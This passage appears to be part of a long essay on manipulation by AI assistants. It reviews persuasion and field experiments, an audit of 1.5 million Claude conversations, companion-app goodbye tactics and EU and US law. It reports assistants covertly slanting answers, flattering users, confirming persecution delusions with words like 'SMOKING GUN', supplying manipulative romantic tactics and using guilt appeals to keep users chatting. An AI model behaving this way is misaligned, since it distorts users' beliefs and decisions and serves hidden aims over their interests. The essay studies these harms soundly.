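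The rival interpretation is that disclosure merely makes people distrustful, so they reject good arguments along with bad ones. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) provides evidence for this. In the study, 2,144 Americans talked to GPT-4.1 about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The model had instructions to correct the belief and remain truthful. Before the chat, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources on the other party's side. In the strongest version, they also saw a picture of Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

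The strongest warning weakened the correction by 28%. Among people who firmly held the mistaken belief, 34% reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22% with it. Democrats and Republicans read opposite warnings about the same model, so at least one warning was wrong, yet the effects on the two parties did not differ significantly. People can evidently discount a truthful assistant for a bad reason, and a fall in persuasion doesn't prove that the original persuasion was unfair.

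People's responses to the intent disclosure don't settle the matter either. They weren't significantly angrier than people who saw no disclosure, they wrote slightly more messages, and they still moved 6.3 points, so they hadn't simply stopped listening. They also reported looking for flaws in the chatbot's arguments, which sounds like the scrutiny Scanlon's autonomous listener is supposed to apply. But people who read the strongest warning about party bias also argued more, and DiGiuseppe and Robison think those people were defending their side.

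A better test would give people either a balanced case or a one-sided one, and truthfully disclose the same purpose to half of each group. Disclosure should weaken the one-sided case more if it improves people's judgment, and weaken both about equally if it only makes people suspicious. None of these experiments made that comparison. The political chatbots argued for one side, which makes them closer to case (b), where the assistant omits the exclusion, than to case (d), where it mentions the exclusion and gives sound reasons. So we don't know whether learning of Alder's instruction would change what the user in (d) decides.

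Telling a user the assistant's purpose might lead her to reject good advice. On the content view, this counts against telling her, because she could end up with a policy that suits her less well. On the channel view, she is entitled to decide how far to trust an adviser with a sponsor, even if she sometimes decides badly. Both views can object to the false warnings of party bias, because a false description of an assistant misleads people just as a false description of a policy does. Evidence that disclosure can cause unwarranted distrust is therefore a strong reason to require that disclosures be true, but a weaker reason to withhold true ones.

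### Disclosure as a remedy

Few deployers are likely to volunteer an intent disclosure. People who saw one in the British study found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it, while the plain AI label had neither effect. A company that wanted to look open without provoking these reactions would choose the label. A deployer could also describe its instructions misleadingly, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

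Even an honest deployer can disclose only what it knows. If a slant comes from training, as it may have in GPT-4o's summaries of historical events, the deployer has no instruction to quote. Users may also stop reading a notice they see every day, and each of these experiments tested a warning that people had seen only once or twice.

Smith and colleagues also worry that their interface may make people feel safe enough to keep talking to an assistant that is still working against them, when the safest response may be to leave. The experiments could not show how many people would leave, because participants had to chat for at least two rounds in the British study and send at least seven messages in Smith and colleagues' study.

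## Evidence from ordinary use of assistants

People who use an assistant at home can stop whenever they like, and few of them open it to argue about politics. A November 2026 field experiment co-authored by the political scientist Joshua Kalla comes much closer to these conditions than experiments that assigned people a conversation. It had 3,160 participants and lasted eight weeks. When the topic under study arose, a chatbot covertly argued against the user's view. This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one overt conversation moved them by 0.36.

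Suppose people's answers on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 25 points. The covert chatbot would then have moved the average by less than one point in eight weeks, and the overt conversation would have moved it by nine points in one sitting.

### Reaching people and convincing them

The earlier paper *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) helps explain the gap. It divides persuasion into a "receive" step, in which a message reaches someone, and an "accept" step, in which it convinces them. An experiment that pays people to discuss housing policy guarantees the first step. In ordinary use, the topic has to come up first, so the average effect depends on how many people hear the argument as well as how much it persuades them.

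The small average of 0.034 could therefore mean that the covert arguments were as convincing as the overt conversation but reached only about 9% of participants, or that they reached everyone but were only about a tenth as convincing. Either way, voters have less to fear from an assistant that waits for politics to come up. But in the first case, a deployer who found a way to raise the topic more often could get a much larger effect.

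Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks that getting someone's attention is harder. An everyday assistant has an advantage over a campaign's chatbot because its users are already paying attention to it, although they are focused on something else, such as a recipe or a spreadsheet.

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots that offer several perspectives, warns that small nudges, such as a selective presentation of facts, can compound into a significant influence. The covert chatbot's total effect was still tiny after eight weeks, which is evidence against rapid accumulation on a topic that has to come up in conversation first. But we can infer little from it about years of use, or about an assistant that slants its answers on many topics at once.

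A small average effect can still matter to a society, as Lazar's example of the thousand buttons suggests. If opinions on a yes-or-no question follow a bell curve centred on the midpoint, a shift of 0.034 standard deviations carries about 1.4% of people across it, or roughly 14,000 in a million users. The chatbot in the experiment opposed whatever each user believed, so its effects on the two sides would partly cancel out. Someone who wanted to swing a vote would push everyone the same way. It is unknown whether the effect would then be as large, but a company with hundreds of millions of users wouldn't need a large effect to swing a vote.

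### An assistant that does not wait

The covert chatbot in the field experiment argued only when the topic arose, which was the main limit on its reach. The assistant in case (e) doesn't have that limit, because it brings up insurance itself in response to a storm. An experiment described in AIhub's *you probably wouldnt notice if an ai chatbot slipped ads* (2026) comes closer to that case. The researchers built a chatbot that worked product suggestions into its conversations based on what the user had said. They had 179 people do everyday online tasks with an ordinary chatbot, one that slipped in undisclosed ads, or one that labelled its sponsored suggestions. Participants did not know that the study was about advertising. The researchers think people easily miss such ads, as the title indicates, but failing to notice an ad is different from acting on it.

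Arguing is also a fairly conspicuous way to influence someone, because a user who favours a policy can see when she is reading a case against it. In (b), the assistant leaves out the flood exclusion, so the user has no opposing argument to notice. The field experiment tested covert argument, not omission, so it can't show that leaving out an option would have an equally small effect.

The field experiment also doesn't cover advice on questions the user has never thought about. People often have political opinions that are years old and tied to their friends and loyalties, but hardly anyone has a settled view on which of two insurers to choose. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, 2026) used a fictional scenario to study people in this position. The 407 participants had no prior knowledge or opinions about it, and an assistant argued against what experts recommended. The results suggest that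 people are more likely to be persuaded by an assistant than by an expert, and more likely to defer to it, even if the assistant doesn't tailor its message. Nothing real depended on the decision, so participants had less reason to be careful than someone insuring her house. Still, the result is a reason not to apply the field experiment's small number to purchases.

### Voters who ask

Some people raise politics with an assistant on purpose. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's news report *دراسة أميركية*, Yale researchers observed about 2,500 regular chatbot users in the 35 American states with Senate races in 2026. Most wanted basic information, such as who was standing, but 36% asked for help choosing a candidate. The 36% figure doesn't apply to voters in general. In a Pew Research Center survey that October, only 8% of American adults said they had used chatbots for election information.

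When people in the Yale study asked for a recommendation without stating their views, only Grok gave one with any regularity, in 14% of conversations. Once people had described their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. The researchers did not assess whether the recommendations were accurate or biased. They noted that an assistant's questions affect what users tell it, and therefore what it recommends. An assistant that asks a voter about taxes but not abortion may recommend a different candidate than one that asks about abortion but not taxes.

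An assistant may also have information about a voter's politics from earlier conversations, without having to ask. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports a preliminary audit by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. In the last days before the midterm elections, 160 people in five states asked ChatGPT the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with its memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), without being told whether memory had been on.

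ChatGPT's answers vary a little every time, so the researchers used the difference between two answers without memory as their baseline. Turning memory on increased the difference by 0.12 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. Answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. These figures describe the slant of the answers, so they can't be compared with the 0.034 in the field experiment, which describes people's attitudes. The audit did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

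The raters found that ChatGPT explicitly recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about voting. The slant seemed to come from emphasis, since the sources and tone hardly differed. Nobody could detect a slant of a tenth of a point in one answer, and a fact-checker might approve every sentence. The researchers found it only because they had four answers to the same question from the same person and could repeat the comparison across 160 accounts.

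It is less obvious whether the slant is a fault. A farmer may be glad that ChatGPT remembers her farm and tells her about agricultural policy first, but less glad to learn that it has been playing down her party's weaknesses. Both changes could produce the same score, and telling them apart would require asking users what they would accept if they saw the two versions side by side.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used a tighter comparison, in which scripted users who were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity revealed that identity and then asked the same question. The topics ranged from abortion and Catalan independence to pineapple on pizza, a case with nothing at stake. The audit found that assistants refused to answer or held back on contentious topics but accommodated their users on non-sensitive ones. Their behaviour also changed between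 versions of the same system, so a favourable result for one model may not hold for its successor.

### Inside 1.5 million conversations

Researchers decide what to ask in audits like these, whereas records of real conversations show what people bring up themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

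The researchers looked for what they call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. The definition doesn't require anyone to have intended these outcomes. It also allows for deference, so a patient who follows a good doctor's advice isn't disempowered. A transcript rarely shows a person's real values, so the researchers mostly measured *potential*, meaning whether the conversation could have had such an effect.

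To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations instead of people. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A stronger model rated the rest from none to severe and looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened. A sign of distorted beliefs might be that the user acted on a delusion, while a sign of distorted actions might be regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition".

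| Distortion of | What counts as severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The assistant confirms delusions or supplies fabricated information | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the assistant | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.018% |

Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three, appearing in about one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%). Severe potential for each of the other two appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. The researchers calculate that 0.076% of a hundred million conversations a day would be about 76,000.

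These rates are less certain than they look. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of the human's, so the model could still have confused moderate cases with severe ones. Because severe cases are so rare, wrongly rating even one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. The study probably also missed some cases, since the screening step lost about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and someone who regrets taking an assistant's advice may never go back to tell it. Sharma and colleagues therefore regard their figures for distortion that actually happened as a probable lower bound.

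The averages also hide large differences between subjects. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. Software development, which made up about 40% of all use, had a rate below 1%.

### Agreement that builds up

When the assistant distorted users' beliefs, it most often did so through sycophantic validation, enthusiastically confirming what they already thought. The second most common mechanism was false precision, in which it gave specific answers to questions that nobody could answer, such as the odds that a former partner would reply. It seldom fabricated facts. In the persuasion experiments, by contrast, models often made false claims because researchers had told them to win an argument.

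In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were persecuting them. Over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, the assistant treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Anyone who read one of those replies would see the fault, but the first replies in such a conversation may have been harder to judge, because believing a worried person about one strange incident can be ordinary kindness. In most of the groups, the problem grew as the conversation went on, commonly as the user sought confirmation and built on it.

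Privacy limits confined the study to single transcripts, so it could not follow people from one conversation to another. A user whose assistant mildly agreed with her suspicions every evening for a month would appear in the data as thirty mild cases, or might not appear at all. The study is therefore best at finding faults that a reader can see within one conversation.

In another group, users asked for romantic messages that they could send word for word. The assistant supplied the text, the emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending it. Some of this advice included psychologically manipulative tactics. The recipient was most exposed to those tactics and had no idea that an assistant was involved. Some users also later regretted sending messages that an assistant had drafted. Some of them said "It wasn't me," which is close to saying that they did not endorse the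 process on reflection.

These conversations could all happen without a sponsor or a hidden instruction, so accounts of manipulation that require intent would not cover them. Kenton and colleagues' definition might cover them if training had rewarded the assistant for winning users' approval.

Sharma and colleagues found some evidence that such answers win approval. Among conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training in place of a human judge. Although its makers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. So an answer that leaves someone worse off can earn a good rating, and training on ratings could then make such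 answers more common.

The evidence doesn't show that training did this to Claude. Few people rate conversations, and those who do may differ from everyone else. The researchers add that the ratings might reflect a lasting human wish to defer. Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time, but the researchers don't attribute the rise to any model because the mix of people leaving ratings may also have changed.

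### When the user says goodbye

A company can also build manipulation into the way a product behaves. Researchers have long studied "dark patterns", designs that steer people, for example by making it tedious to cancel a subscription. There is now a separate literature on manipulative design in chatbots, including a 2026 study by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group. A single message can be an instance of such a design without proving that the design exists, because a design is something a product does repeatedly.

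Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined how companion apps, whose chatbots play the part of a friend or partner, reply when a user says goodbye. *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (Lachman, 2026) describes research on the tactics chatbots use at this point, including "guilt appeals" and "fear-of-missing-out hooks". The chatbot might say it will be lonely without the user, for example, or hint at a secret it was about to share. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that such appeals can prolong the conversation.

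This may be the easiest fault in ordinary use to see in a single message. A guilt appeal is pressure of the kind Faden, Beauchamp and King had in mind, and it is visible in the words themselves. But a hook such as "I wanted to tell you something" is harmless in the middle of a chat and becomes a device for keeping someone there only when it follows the user's goodbye. To detect the hook, an inspector would need the user's message as well as the reply, and would have to consider timing, which belongs to the channel.

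One clingy reply could be an accident, since a model trained on fiction will sometimes write like a jealous lover. If the app gives such replies to a large share of goodbyes, and much less often at other times, chance is unlikely to explain it. On Klenk's account, the pattern is manipulative if it persisted because it made sessions longer. Transcripts can't show whether that is why it persisted, though the company's own test results might.

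Lachman calls these strategies deliberate, but the replies can't show that they are. An app could come to use guilt without anyone having chosen it, through automatic selection like that of software that keeps whichever web page sells most.

Asking users may not reveal such faults either. *When History Overrides Intent* cites research in which people mistook some manipulative chatbot behaviours for ordinary assistance. Someone who thinks her companion chatbot is being affectionate won't report a dark pattern, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that an app treats its users well.

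### Taking the user's side

Sycophancy in everyday quarrels is less dramatic than confirming a delusion, but probably far more common. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in March 2026 that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, on average. This is a relative increase, so if humans approved of four actions in ten, the chatbots would approve of about six.

Cheng and colleagues then ran experiments in which people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Half talked to a sycophantic chatbot and half to a non-sycophantic one. The first group was more convinced that they had been in the right and less inclined to think they should apologise.

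A single message seldom reveals this fault. "You were right to be annoyed" may be good advice, and a transcript gives only one side of the quarrel. An auditor could describe the same quarrel to the assistant twice, once from each person's point of view. If the assistant tells each person that they were right and the other was wrong, at least one answer is mistaken, although either might have looked reasonable alone. The test works like swapping Alder and Birch to find a hidden sponsor, except that here the assistant favours the user.

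That makes the fault hard to fit into either view of manipulation. The user is harmed by content, an opinion that is too kind to her. But the assistant gave that opinion because of a fault in the channel, a tendency to approve that would have produced the same answer if she had behaved worse. A user whom the assistant rightly told that she had nothing to apologise for is in much the same position as the 600 people in the earlier example, who were well suited to the policy that the sponsored assistant recommended to everyone.

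Sycophancy can also produce case (b) without a sponsor. Suppose the insurance user says that she likes Alder and is sure her street has never flooded. A sycophantic assistant might praise her good sense and never mention the exclusion. A rule that stopped insurers from paying to influence the answers would not help her.

### Memory, warmth and agreement

Morrin and colleagues treat memory, warmth and agreement as design settings that a company could turn up or down. These settings, separately or together, may explain much of the harm in the records, but this is still a hypothesis. The conversations with Claude can't test it, because nobody randomly assigned users to a warmer or more forgetful version.

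Some evidence supports parts of the idea. The Princeton audit changed only the memory setting and found a small change in what ChatGPT emphasised. In experiments, Cheng and colleagues varied how much the assistant agreed with people, and those people's judgments of their own conduct changed with it.

The settings may also interact in ways that are hard to predict. Yazan's experiment gave each participant an assistant that was warm, one that framed its message in terms of their interests and background, one that did both, or one that did neither. Warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive, and so did personal framing alone, but the two in combination increased persuasion. If that holds elsewhere, a company that tested each setting separately might conclude that both were harmless and then release a product that combined them.

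The experiment tested only one use of memory, personal framing, in a fictional scenario on a single occasion, so it can't show how people would be affected by months with a companion that remembers everything. Warmth and framing had no detectable effect on how much people relied on the assistant when they made a decision. Yazan concludes that experiments should measure decisions as well as opinions.

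### Harm compared with what?

Ben Tappin, who worked on the large British persuasion experiments, thinks that much of this research leaves out a necessary comparison. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, he says the question should always be "Compared to what?" A chatbot's effect on a person is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which depends on what she would have done instead.

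Tappin's main example is the study by Cheng and colleagues. It found chatbots more approving than humans, but those humans were mostly advice columnists and anonymous strangers on Reddit. Without a chatbot, a user would more likely have complained about a quarrel to her husband or a friend, who might have flattered her even more. In one experiment, the non-sycophantic chatbot was also instructed to regard the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The study thus compares a more sycophantic AI with a less sycophantic one, which Tappin says it is well designed to do, but it doesn't measure what happens to someone who starts confiding in a chatbot.

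Whether an assistant seems good for people can depend on what it is compared with. In an experiment on loneliness that Tappin describes, people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Talking to the chatbot and talking to the stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, and the other two activities did not reduce it. The chatbot did better than YouTube, but it might have done worse than an evening with friends, which the study did not include. Similarly, people who used ChatGPT to explore crime rates and vaccine safety ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who looked nothing up, but their beliefs were no more accurate than those of people who searched the web.

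The objection also applies to the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations. Friends and online forums encourage delusions and bad romantic tactics too, and the study has no comparable figure for them. Its rates therefore measure how often Claude conversations have the potential to distort someone's beliefs, but not whether people's beliefs are more distorted because Claude exists. In the lawsuits that link chatbots to suicides, it is similarly hard to know what would have happened without the chatbots.

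Tappin admits that the right comparison is hard to find. Researchers could ask people to keep diaries or to give up their assistants for a while, as others have done with social media. But widespread use of assistants can change the alternatives to them. For example, a friend whom a user would once have called may be less available because she is talking to her own chatbot.

Tappin's argument is strongest on whether people are better or worse off for using assistants. A company deciding how sycophantic to make its next model faces a different question, and to answer it the company should compare two versions of the AI. Tappin allows for this, saying that no comparison is inherently more correct than another and that each suits a different goal. A company can't excuse a flattering model by pointing out that husbands flatter too if it could have released a more candid model without giving up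 much.

His argument also concerns only harm. On the channel view, the user in (d) can object to the hidden instruction even if she would otherwise have gone to an incompetent broker and bought a worse policy. On the content view, doing better than she would have with the broker is one more reason for her to be satisfied.

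## How laws and courts draw the line

Tappin's question, "Compared to what?", is also part of a legal test. The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation by AI systems, but only if it leads someone to a decision she would not otherwise have made. If a user would have bought the same policy anyway, the ban does not apply, however the assistant treated her.

Laws are imperfect evidence of what legislators consider wrong. Legislators may decline to ban a practice they think is wrong because inspectors couldn't prove it, or because people don't trust officials with the power to forbid it. The second reason matters most in American law, where the main dispute is how far the government may control what an AI system tells people.

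### The European ban, element by element

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since February 2025, but formal enforcement began only on 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. The official interpretation is in the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory describes as non-binding. To show a breach, a regulator has to establish a technique, a distortion of behaviour, an impaired decision and significant harm.

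The technique can be subliminal, manipulative or deceptive. The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, which work beyond a person's consciousness. The European Parliament added the other two by amendment, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. Without those additions, the ban would have resembled the philosophical view that manipulation bypasses reasoning, and it would hardly have applied to an assistant that persuades people in plain sentences.

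According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission defines purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are designed to influence, alter or control behaviour, or that objectively aim to do so, such as background audio that makes people anxious. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people, as when a chatbot imitates a friend's voice.

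The Future of Privacy Forum reads the ban as applying even when no one intends the manipulation, although the word "purposefully" suggests that someone must. An "objective" aim is close to what Klenk calls a function, so the ban might cover software that learned by itself which web page misleads the most customers. But the ban may not cover merely incidental manipulation, and under a recital to the Act, regulators may be unable to presume intent if something external to the system causes the distortion.

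The technique must also materially distort a person's behaviour by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision, and so cause them to decide differently. This part of the ban comes closest to protecting listener autonomy. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the aim as preventing systems from reducing people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends". Renzo makes a very similar complaint, that manipulators pursue their ends by using a person's own reasoning.

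Finally, the decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to the user, another person or a group. A breach can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Partly because the fines are high, the European Commission wants regulators to interpret the prohibitions narrowly.

### The insurance answers under Article 5

The table applies these elements to the five insurance answers, assuming that the deployer arranged each one to sell Alder and that the user bought it.

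| Answer | Prohibited technique? | Different decision? | Significant harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) False statement | Yes, deceptive | Yes, if flood cover mattered to her | Yes, if a flood is likely enough |
| (b) Omitted exclusion | Yes, if the answer as a whole misleads | Yes, if flood cover mattered to her | Yes, if a flood is likely enough |
| (c) Paid first place | Doubtful | Only if the position swayed her | Unlikely, since she could read the exclusion |
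| (d) Hidden instruction | Doubtful | No, if impartial advice would have been the same | Unlikely |
| (e) Storm | Possibly, if the timing exploits her fear | Perhaps | Unlikely, since the information is accurate |

Even (a), the plainest falsehood, may not break the law. Article 5 doesn't require the harm to be physical, so an uninsured flood could qualify, but floods are rare. If a house like hers floods once in a hundred years, her chance of a flood within ten years is just under 10%, which few people would call likely. But if the assistant misleads a thousand such customers, an average of ten will be flooded each year. The ban covers harm to groups, so a regulator could reasonably consider these customers together.

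In (b), much depends on why the assistant left out the exclusion. A deployer that told the assistant not to mention exclusions has plainly used a deceptive technique. If the search returned only Alder's marketing page, the deployer could argue that the omission was incidental and came from outside the system.

The ban probably doesn't cover the hidden instruction in (d) at all. Of the thousand customers in the earlier example, the 400 better suited to Birch might have a case if the advice was misleading and their losses were large enough. The other 600 would not, because impartial advice would have led them to the same decision. For them, Article 5 gives the same result as the content view.

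But a neighbouring rule is closer to the channel view. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort her behaviour in a significantly harmful way. It doesn't require deception or an impaired ability to make an informed decision, so an accurate recommendation could break the rule because of who received it. Fear during a storm isn't a listed vulnerability, so the rule probably doesn't cover (e). The models that promoted payday lenders to a simulated customer in financial distress are a much better fit, since her economic situation made her vulnerable and the loans could have done her serious harm.

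The ban applies to model makers as well as deployers. The European Commission gives the example of a general-purpose chatbot that might manipulate people and cause significant harm. It expects the maker to build in safeguards before release and deployers not to bypass them. GPT-5.2's resistance to promoting conspiracy theories suggests such safeguards are feasible.

An answer that Article 5 of the AI Act doesn't prohibit can still be illegal under EU consumer law, including the directive on unfair commercial practices. A hidden sponsor might therefore be liable under consumer law without proof of the significant harm that the AI Act requires. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that the Commission's guidelines don't treat personalised ads as inherently manipulative.

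Gradual harm is harder for the law to address. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, considers a chatbot that reinforces someone's low mood over months or years through conversations that each seem insignificant. Although the Act covers harm that accumulates, Krook thinks it is unlikely to prevent this kind. The early replies may look harmless, as in the Claude conversations. A regulator would have to show that a long series of such replies amounted to a prohibited technique and changed what the user did.

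### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Article 50 of the AI Act applies much more widely than the ban on manipulation but requires much less. Among other things, it obliges providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system. Breaches can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

Despite some confusion about a delay, the duty to tell users about the AI has applied since 2 August 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) confirms. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July and postponed some of the Act's other deadlines, including those for high-risk systems. The amendment also gave systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December to comply with a different part of Article 50, which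 requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports that the Commission adopted guidelines on all the transparency duties on 20 July.

All five insurance answers would satisfy the duty if the user knew that she was talking to an AI, even if she didn't know about Alder. In the British disclosure experiment, a label modelled on Article 50 made no measurable difference to persuasion. Krook cites evidence that labels can even deepen people's trust in an AI. The experiment doesn't support that claim, but it suggests that Article 50 offers little protection against an assistant with a hidden purpose.

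The duty in Article 50 is still useful because it deals directly with one kind of deception. Someone who confides in an AI she mistakes for a person has a false belief that matters to her, even if nobody is trying to sell her anything. But compliance with Article 50 is not evidence that an assistant gives impartial advice.

### Three kinds of restriction in American law

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, applies ordinary First Amendment principles to AI, starting with speech the amendment doesn't protect, such as libel, extortion and false commercial advertising. If a human has no right to say something, a company doesn't gain that right by having an AI say it.

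In April 2023, Sunstein asked ChatGPT to write false advertisements. It refused to write one claiming that chocolate brownies prevent cancer, but it wrote one making that claim about aspirin, complete with satisfied customers. The government could ban the aspirin advertisement, and it could probably also ban an assistant's false claim about flood cover, since that is false advertising too. Holding the company liable for damages might be harder if nobody there knew what the assistant would say. Sunstein thinks courts may then have to ask whether the people responsible were reckless or negligent.

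For speech that the Constitution does protect, the outcome depends on the kind of restriction.

- *Viewpoint-based* restrictions target one side of a question. Sunstein's example is a law forbidding AI to make negative statements about the president. Courts almost always strike these down.
- *Content-based* restrictions can also target a whole subject, for instance by forbidding AI to discuss foreign policy. These face strict scrutiny, which means that the government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. They usually fail.
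- *Content-neutral* restrictions don't depend on the message. A ban on language models that break general privacy law would be one. Courts often uphold such rules if they serve a significant interest, are narrowly tailored to it, and leave people other ways to communicate.

A content-neutral law can still fail in court. Sunstein expects that courts would strike down a law allowing people to use AI only between 9:00 and 9:15 in the evening, even though it would treat every message alike.

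A rule about selection isn't automatically content-neutral either. A law like Political Bias, Brown's hypothetical ban on slanted chatbots, would depend on the content of the answers, because an official would have to decide which views were missing. A ban on paying for first place, as in (c), would be much easier to defend as content-neutral, since an official could enforce it from the contracts alone.

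### Readers' rights and editors' rights

Even if an AI has no free speech rights of its own, its users can rely on a right to receive information, which American courts have long recognised. Two older cases illustrate this right.

*Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) concerned a federal law that let the post office hold back foreign "communist political propaganda" until the addressee sent in a card asking for it. The Supreme Court held that this requirement violated the rights of Corliss Lamont, who wanted his copy of the *Peking Review*. In *The Listener's First Amendment*, Dobson Santiago (2026) stresses Justice William Brennan's point, made in a separate opinion, that the addressees didn't need to rely on the senders' right to free speech, which was doubtful because the senders were foreign governments. A chatbot's user would be in much the same position, with no need to rely on any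 right of the chatbot to free speech.

In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that stopped pharmacists from advertising prescription drug prices, partly because a customer could be even more interested in such information than in the day's most urgent political debate. The speech was purely commercial, which reduced its protection but did not remove it.

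In both cases the government restricted access to information, by making the *Peking Review* harder to get and by keeping pharmacists' prices from customers. The Court accepted that this could violate a reader's or customer's rights even though nobody had told her anything false. The First Amendment doesn't forbid a private company to do something similar, so these cases give the user in (b) no claim against her assistant's deployer. But they suggest that American law readily recognises the loss of information as an injury.

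Sunstein relies more on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which American academics wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had kept out of the country. The Court agreed that their rights as listeners were at stake, but ruled for the government because of its wide powers over immigration. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) accepts the right to receive information but leaves *Mandel* off his list of supporting decisions, calling it "a wash". *Lamont* seems the safer precedent, since the reader won that case.

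Companies that choose what people see also have rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered state laws that restricted how social media platforms moderate and rank posts. A majority explained that choosing and organising the items in a compilation is expressive, even if other people wrote them. The Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not properly considered how the laws would apply across all their uses, so this explanation wasn't strictly the basis of the ruling. But the Court gave it to guide the lower courts, and they can hardly ignore it.

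*Moody* complicates the channel view because selection and placement can be protected speech. An assistant's maker could argue that it acts as an editor when it trains a model to prefer some sources to others. Barthold makes this argument and points out that people were angry when Google's image generator produced historically absurd pictures in 2024 because they held Google responsible for the choices behind them.

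Justice Amy Coney Barrett was less sure. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, she asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a company lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Peters, in *Machine Manipulation*, had already argued that AI editing of social media deserves less protection than human editing. He thinks platforms use AI to manipulate people's behaviour and preferences, and that they give up the independent judgment that editors' rights protect when they hand decisions to a machine. Barthold replies that some earlier human choice is enough for protection, since Jackson Pollock's paintings are clearly protected even though he didn't know where each drop of paint would land.

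If courts require a human choice, an unsponsored answer may have weak protection as speech because nobody decided what it should say. A hidden sponsor's instruction to recommend Alder is clearly a human choice, so the recommendation in (d) might count as speech more easily than an impartial one, although the government could still regulate it more freely as advertising.

### What the court decided in Garcia

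*Garcia v. Character Technologies* also tested these arguments. Sewell Setzer III, who was fourteen, died by suicide after months of intimate exchanges with a Character Technologies chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, two of its founders and Google. Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company argued that courts had long dismissed similar claims over books, films and games, and that a ruling for Garcia would violate its users' right to receive speech.

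Judge Anne Conway ruled on the motion in May 2025. She accepted that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She thought the company had listed other protected media without explaining how its chatbot resembled them. She treated the chatbot as a product for the claims of defective design and failure to warn, and let those claims continue. According to the Free Speech Center, she also let claims against Google go forward. Legal Newsline reported that she dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

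Courthouse News described the order as finding that the company's language models "are not speech", but in the passage it quoted, the court only declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that they are. The company could have raised the point again with a better argument.

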